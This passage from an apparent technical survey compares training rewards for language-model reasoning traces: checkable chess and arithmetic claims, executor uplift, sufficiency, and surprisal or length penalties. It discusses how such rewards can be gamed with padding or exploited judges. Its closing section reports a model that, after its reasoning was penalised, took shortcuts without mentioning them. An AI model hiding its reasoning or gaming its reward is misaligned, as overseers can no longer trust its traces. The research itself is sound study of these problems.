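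A developer could combine the two approaches by using a privacy detector to list the private details in a trace, then deleting each one and checking whether a chosen reader still reaches the same decision. For the refund trace, this works only if the detector lists the divorce, and a detector that looks for names and numbers would miss it.

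## Rewards that use checkable claims, sufficiency or brevity

To change how a model writes its reasoning traces, a developer has to change the training reward, because editing a finished trace doesn't affect the next one. A judge's overall grade can serve as the reward, but policies learn to exploit it. Several newer rewards instead measure something narrower, such as whether the trace's claims are true, whether another model can use the trace, or how long it is.

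### What an outcome reward does to the trace

Yu and colleagues, who devised the sufficiency and causal importance scores, trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. Causal importance, which measures how much the model's answer depends on its trace, fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

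They then trained the model to answer the same puzzles without reasoning. On the tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, it did about five percentage points better without reasoning. On the other tasks, it did 18 points better with reasoning. Training with an outcome reward therefore seems to produce low scores mainly on tasks where the model doesn't need a trace. On a set of hard mathematics problems, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

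Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, studied the same problem in chess, where a program can check most of what a trace claims. Their models compare several moves, estimate the chance of winning after each one and then choose. A choice is consistent if the model picks the move to which it gave the highest chance. These are the results for two models with 8 billion parameters:

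| Model | Training | Best move chosen | Consistent choices | Average error in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Example traces only | 21.2% | 96.1% | 31.0 |
| Qwen3 | Then outcome reward | 53.4% | 72.1% | 45.2 |
| Qwen3 | Then outcome and claims | 53.6% | 97.8% | 21.8 |
| Llama, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Example traces only | 21.5% | 97.8% | 34.6 |
| Llama, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Then outcome reward | 54.1% | 31.2% | 73.2 |
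| Llama, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Then outcome and claims | 54.5% | 98.5% | 28.6 |

With the outcome reward, both models became much better at choosing moves and worse at explaining them. The Llama model contradicted its own analysis in nearly 70% of positions. Some of the increase in win-rate error may come from missing estimates, because Kim and colleagues count each of those as an error of 100 points.

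### Claims that a program can check

The third row for each model shows the effect of rewarding the claims as well. Kim and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on 10,000 synthetic, fixed-format traces. For each of three moves, a trace states whether the move captures a piece, gives check or forces mate, how play might continue, and who is ahead and by how much. Because the wording is regular, a program can extract each claim by pattern matching and check it against the rules of chess or the output of Stockfish, a strong chess engine.

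The reward for a trace is

$$R = R_{\text{form}} + R_{\text{acc}} + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k r_k,$$

where $R_{\text{form}}$ rewards a properly formatted answer, $R_{\text{acc}}$ rewards a good move, and $r_k$ is the score from 0 to 1 for the $k$-th type of claim. The weights $w_k$ add up to 1, and $\lambda$, which sets the importance of the claims, was also 1. Numerical claims can earn partial credit. A win rate within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's earns 1, and the score falls steadily to 0 at an error of 10 points, so an estimate that is 5 points off earns about 0.51. A missing claim earns nothing.

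The weights change during training:

$$w_k \propto \exp\left(\frac{1-\mu_k}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\mu_k$ is a running average of the model's score on that type of claim and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favor weak areas. No weight can fall below a set minimum. The models soon learned to recognize checks, so the weight of those claims dropped from 0.14 to the minimum of 0.05 within 20 updates. Predicting the continuation remained difficult, and its weight rose to 0.24.

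The smaller error in win rates is better evidence than the high consistency in the table. Consistency was one of the rewarded claims, and a model could also achieve it by choosing a move first and then assigning that move the highest win rate. To reduce the error, the models had to come closer to Stockfish's numbers on positions they had not trained on.

The method also worked on school arithmetic, where a program can recalculate each sum. Kim and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. With the outcome reward alone, it reached 76.0% accuracy and 65.8% of its sums were correct. When they also rewarded correct sums and consistent answers, accuracy was 76.3% and 90.5% of the sums were correct.

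Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the program with an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, which graded the chess traces on relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. Two other LLM judges then scored the resulting traces from 1 to 5. GPT-4o gave an average of 2.25 to traces from the model trained on GPT-4o-mini's grades and 3.42 to traces from the model trained on checked claims. Gemini 3 Flash gave 2.65 and 3.50. Both gave 2.71 to traces from a model trained on outcomes alone, so training on GPT-4o-mini's grades did not improve the traces by either judge's scores. The model trained on those grades had learned to write in an informal, think-aloud style, which GPT-4o-mini may have graded highly because it looked careful.

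Checking claims added about 3% to the time for each training update, compared with roughly 25% for the judge. Most of the work comes before training, when someone has to design the format, produce thousands of example traces and find a reliable source to check claims against. Kim and colleagues had a free database of analyzed chess positions and an engine that plays better than any person, but most subjects have no equivalent.

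A shop has the records to check a refund decision. It could require the model to state the order date, the request date, the number of days between them, the limit and the decision. A program could look up the dates and the limit and redo the subtraction. If the format had no place for the customer's circumstances, the trace would probably leave out the divorce, but because of the format rather than the check. If the shop added a field for circumstances, "divorce" would pass the check because the customer mentioned one. So before training starts, somebody has to know which facts a refund depends on.

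The reward also has no term for claims that are true but add nothing. After training, the Llama model analyzed an average of 4.9 different moves per position, although its example traces covered three. The extra moves might be thorough analysis or padding, and an accuracy score can't distinguish them. A reward for the share of correct sums would be even easier to exploit. A trace with four correct sums out of five scores 0.8, and adding five trivial ones such as 1 + 1 = 2 would raise its score to 0.9.

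### Whether another model can use the trace

*Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) tests the trace on a reader. Its method, TraceLift, divides the work between a planner, which writes the trace, and an executor, which reads the problem and the trace and produces the answer. Only the planner learns. Its reward is

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}V + \tfrac{1}{2}\,q\,(\hat{p} - \hat{p}_0),$$

where $V$ is 1 if the executor's answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and $q$ is a quality score for the trace, from 0 to 1. The executor also attempts the problem three times with the trace and three times without it. $\hat{p}$ and $\hat{p}_0$ are its success rates, and the difference between them is the uplift.

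Suppose an executor makes the right refund decision once in three attempts without a trace and every time with one. If the trace has a quality of 0.9, its reward is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.67 = 0.80$. A well-written trace that doesn't help the executor gets no credit for its quality.

The quality score comes from a reward model trained on 6,000 problems. Each problem had a good reference trace and several copies with planted flaws, such as a wrong operation, a missing case or an unsupported conclusion. On new mathematics problems, the reward model scored the reference above a flawed copy 99.2% of the time. These are the results of training a Qwen2.5-7B planner with different rewards and testing it on four sets of programming problems:

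| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Correct code only | 52.28% |
| Correct code, and quality without uplift | 51.55% |
| Quality and uplift, without correct code | 52.69% |
| All three, with a prompted LLM judge scoring quality | 51.54% |
| All three, with the trained reward model | 54.89% |

The judge, a general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B model that received the same rubric, gave the highest possible score to 95.5% of 600 sampled traces. When $q$ is 1 for every trace, the reward depends only on whether the executor succeeds. GRPO compares traces for the same problem, so $\hat{p}_0$ is the same for all of them and cancels out, leaving an outcome reward with a few extra attempts.

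It is therefore odd that the judge did slightly worse than the plain outcome reward, though the difference of 0.7 percentage points is probably noise. Raising the number of attempts from three to five should have made the uplift more precise, but the full method then solved only 53.18% of the problems. The trained reward model's lead of 3.35 points over the judge is larger, but some of it could also be noise. A stronger judge might also have used more of the scale.

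Near the end of training, the planner's traces averaged 136 tokens, compared with 166 for the planner trained only on correct code, so the first planner's gains didn't come from writing more.

The reward still depends little on whether a trace contains unneeded information. If the executor can decide the refund correctly every time without help, the uplift can't be positive. Every trace that leads to three correct decisions then earns 0.5, whether or not it mentions the divorce, the limit or anything else. On a harder case, mentioning the divorce would reduce the uplift only if it confused the executor.

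The quality score doesn't clearly fill the gap. The reward model ranked traces with wordy filler, one type of planted flaw, below the reference 99.3% of the time, but the filler replaced useful reasoning, and these traces averaged 235 words, compared with 50 for the references. They are much easier to recognize than one true, unneeded sentence in an otherwise complete trace.

### Rewarding sufficiency and causal importance

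Yu and colleagues added their own scores to the outcome reward, one at a time:

$$R = R_{\text{out}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = R_{\text{out}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}.$$

SR is the sufficiency score, which is either 0 or 1, and GPT-4o-mini is the verifier. CIR is the causal importance score, measured at only ten points in each trace to save computation. The best weights were $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, so a sufficient trace with a wrong answer could get as much reward as an insufficient one with a right answer.

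Each reward raised the score it targeted and generally raised the other score too, while accuracy stayed close to that of the outcome reward alone. The gains in sufficiency remained under Yu and colleagues' stricter version of the test, so the model had not simply learned to copy the question into its trace. In three further runs with the causal importance reward, final accuracy again matched the baseline, although the model learned more slowly at first. They could not afford to repeat the sufficiency runs, because every trace required calls to a commercial model.

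The new rewards did not help the model solve puzzles that it almost never solved beforehand. They can favor the better of two traces, but the model has to write a good one first. Fine-tuning on example traces avoids this problem. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both scores had collapsed and fine-tuned the model on traces written by OpenAI's o3-mini before training it with the outcome reward. With 64 examples, sufficiency ended at about 0.65 and causal importance at about 0.4, compared with below 0.1 and about 0.05 without examples.

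Compared with fine-tuning on examples, adding the scores to the reward also produced traces with more concrete steps and explicit calculations but less varied language, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. A clerk who reads refund decisions all day might prefer plain, repetitive wording, but the loss of variety could also mean that the model had learned a template that scores well with the verifier. GPT-4o-mini was also the verifier for the sufficiency reward.

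For the refund trace, the sufficiency reward would encourage the model to state the 30-day limit, because a reader without the policy needs it, but it wouldn't discourage the model from mentioning the divorce. The causal importance reward could even encourage the model to open with the divorce, because an irrelevant preamble can still raise the score when it is measured at ten points instead of every token.

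### Charging for length or surprise

None of these rewards discourages a model from adding a harmless sentence, but a length penalty can. A simple one subtracts a fixed amount for each token, while other versions penalize the distance from a target length. These penalties can reduce accuracy. Massoli and colleagues tested a public version of the model DeepScaleR-1.5B that had been trained to match a target length. It used 72% fewer tokens than the original on a US mathematics competition, but its accuracy fell from 38.2% to 24.4%.

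Their alternative charges more for some tokens than for others. It comes from the conditional information bottleneck, which favors traces that help with the answer while carrying little information about the question. The reward is

$$R = \mathbf{1}\{\text{answer correct}\} + \beta \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log Q(z_t \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1}),$$

where $z_t$ is the $t$-th of the trace's $n$ tokens and $Q$ is a separate language model, called the prior, that never sees the question. Each logarithm is negative or zero, so every token costs $\beta$ times its surprisal. With $\beta = 0.00005$, a 5,000-token trace with an average surprisal of 0.6 costs 0.15, and a correct answer earns 0.85 in total.

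An ordinary length penalty is a special case. If the prior gives the same probability to every token in a vocabulary of size $|V|$, each token has a surprisal of $\log |V|$ and the total cost is

$$\beta\, n \log |V|,$$

which depends only on length.

*Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck* (Lei, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) had already based a training method on the information bottleneck, though not to shorten traces. The method encourages the model to stay uncertain at tokens with a high advantage, and accuracy on competition mathematics rose by about two percentage points. In GRPO-style training, every token in an output has the same advantage, so the method can't identify which parts of a trace are needed.

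Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *InfoDensity*, reward traces that become predictable quickly and stay that way. They divide each trace into $T$ chunks of 50 tokens and calculate $H_t$, the model's average uncertainty about the next token in chunk $t$. This is different from its uncertainty about the final answer. The quality score is

$$R_{\text{quality}} = 1 - \frac{1}{T \log 20} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max(H_t, H_{t+1}, \ldots, H_T).$$

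The maximum means that a burst of uncertainty late in the trace counts against all the chunks before it. The division by $\log 20$ keeps the score between 0 and 1, because they calculate uncertainty over the 20 most likely tokens. They then multiply the score by a term for length:

$$R = R_{\text{quality}} \cdot \exp\left(-\lambda\,\frac{L - \mu_L}{\sigma_L}\right),$$

where $L$ is the length of the output and $\mu_L$ and $\sigma_L$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths in its group. Wrong answers get 0.

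Both methods cut a large share of the text, usually with little or no loss of accuracy:

| Model | Reward | Accuracy, before and after | Average tokens, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Surprisal, small prior | 44.8% → 46.3% | 6,747 → 5,101 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Surprisal, larger prior | 44.8% → 44.7% | 6,747 → 3,370 |
| DLER-7B | Surprisal, low $\beta$ | 54.4% → 54.5% | 2,468 → 2,076 |
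| DLER-7B | Surprisal, high $\beta$ | 54.4% → 52.9% | 2,468 → 1,640 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled 1.5B | InfoDensity | 36.5% → 50.8% | 11,100 → 7,500 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled 7B | InfoDensity | 58.1% → 72.2% | 8,500 → 4,500 |
| Qwen3-8B | InfoDensity | 74.0% → 78.1% | 8,900 → 4,200 |

The two groups of results use different test problems, so they don't show which reward is better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's large gain with InfoDensity came mostly from finishing its answers within the 16,384-token limit. The original model failed 381 of 768 test questions. Training fixed 27.6% of these failures, and in almost all of those cases the original model had run out of tokens before it answered. On Qwen3-8B, O1-Pruner, an earlier method based only on length, reached 76.3% with about 4,000 tokens, not far behind InfoDensity.

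The pressure for brevity also has to stay mild. With $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 0.1, the small model's accuracy on validation problems reached 57% to 60%. With $\lambda = 0.5$, its answers became extremely short and accuracy dropped to around 37%.

### Unneeded information or predictable text

Massoli and colleagues argue that their reward removes redundant reasoning, while a length penalty cuts all reasoning alike. Their best evidence, from models that write traces of about equal length, shows that the prior helps to choose what to cut. With DeepScaleR-1.5B, the surprisal reward gave 49.9% accuracy at 5,113 tokens, and a plain length penalty gave 46.0% at 5,224. With DLER-1.5B, the surprisal reward's accuracy was 1.6 percentage points higher.

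They also counted phrases such as "Wait", "Let me check" and "Alternatively" as signs of redundancy. In DeepScaleR's traces, these phrases occurred 12.2 times per 1,000 tokens with the length penalty and 7.5 times with the surprisal reward. Like other handcrafted keyword metrics, this count can't separate redundant steps from useful ones, because "Wait" can introduce a needless second check or the correction of a real mistake. The keyword score used for the LIMO dataset treats "check" as a sign of good reasoning.

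Which steps are unneeded depends on the reader, as one of their examples shows. The problem gives 912,673 as the cube of a two-digit number and asks for the sum of that number's digits. The original trace tries 98, finds that its cube is too large, and then multiplies out 97 × 97 × 97. The compressed trace cuts the length from 965 tokens to 210 by leaving out both the attempt with 98 and the multiplication. It gives the cube root as approximately 97, "since $97^3 = 912{,}673$". A reader who only wants the answer doesn't need the failed attempt, but a person checking the compressed trace would have to redo the multiplication. Another compressed trace, about the sides of a triangle, still includes a condition along with a note that it is always true.

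The formula penalizes predictable tokens least and surprising ones most, so it doesn't target predictable text either. Massoli and colleagues nevertheless found that the most predictable stretches of text had disappeared from the compressed traces. This is probably because they measured predictability with a model that was given the question, while the prior in the reward was not. Text that repeats the question is easy for the first model to predict but hard for the prior, so the reward penalizes it heavily.

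This would penalize the step about the divorce. The prior isn't given the customer's message, so it would assign the word a low probability, and the penalty would be relatively large. But the prior isn't given the refund policy either, so the 30-day limit would also be penalized. Massoli and colleagues acknowledge that surprisal can penalize necessary tokens, and they rely on the accuracy reward to protect them. That works for tokens the model itself needs. But a model that can see the policy may decide correctly without writing down the limit, so training could remove both steps, and a customer who sees only the trace wouldn't learn the reason for the refusal. The sufficiency reward would favor keeping the limit, so a developer who combined the two rewards would have to decide which reader to prioritize.

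InfoDensity could treat the divorce in the opposite way. The model has read the customer's message, so copying from it involves little uncertainty, and predictable text can raise the quality score. Suppose a trace has four chunks with uncertainties of 1.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3. The running maximums are 1.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, which gives a quality of 0.72. Adding two chunks of predictable text with an uncertainty of 0.1 each raises the quality to 0.81. The length term offsets only part of this gain. With Wei and colleagues' usual setting of $\lambda = 0.05$, a trace one standard deviation longer than average loses about 5% of its reward. If the original trace was of average length and the padding made it that much longer, its reward would still rise from 0.72 to 0.77.

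The traces became shorter in the reported training, so the models did not learn to exploit this. But the calculation shows that the score measures how predictable the text is, not whether anyone needs it. Wei and colleagues describe two kinds of bad step, wrong and redundant, but they tested their signal only by comparing correct steps with wrong ones. For single steps, the drop in uncertainty separated the two at close to chance level, with an AUC between 0.49 and 0.53. They switched to whole traces because correct ones tended to end with lower uncertainty. A reward built this way can favor confident, correct traces without identifying unneeded steps.

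### Penalizing what a trace says

Instead of using a general measure, a developer could subtract points whenever a trace mentions a customer's private life, such as a divorce. The policy might then learn to ignore the divorce, as the developer wants, or to stop mentioning it while still letting it influence the decision. Both responses avoid the penalty, and the traces would look the same.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Afterwards, openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

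The danger is greatest when the penalized content affects the decision. If the model approved a late refund because of the customer's divorce, the sentence about the divorce would be the most useful one in the trace, since the manager could learn from it why the model broke the policy. Whether the sentence is unneeded therefore depends on whether the divorce affected the decision, and a reward based only on the text can't determine that. The developer would have to remove the divorce from the customer's message, run the model again and see whether the decision changes.
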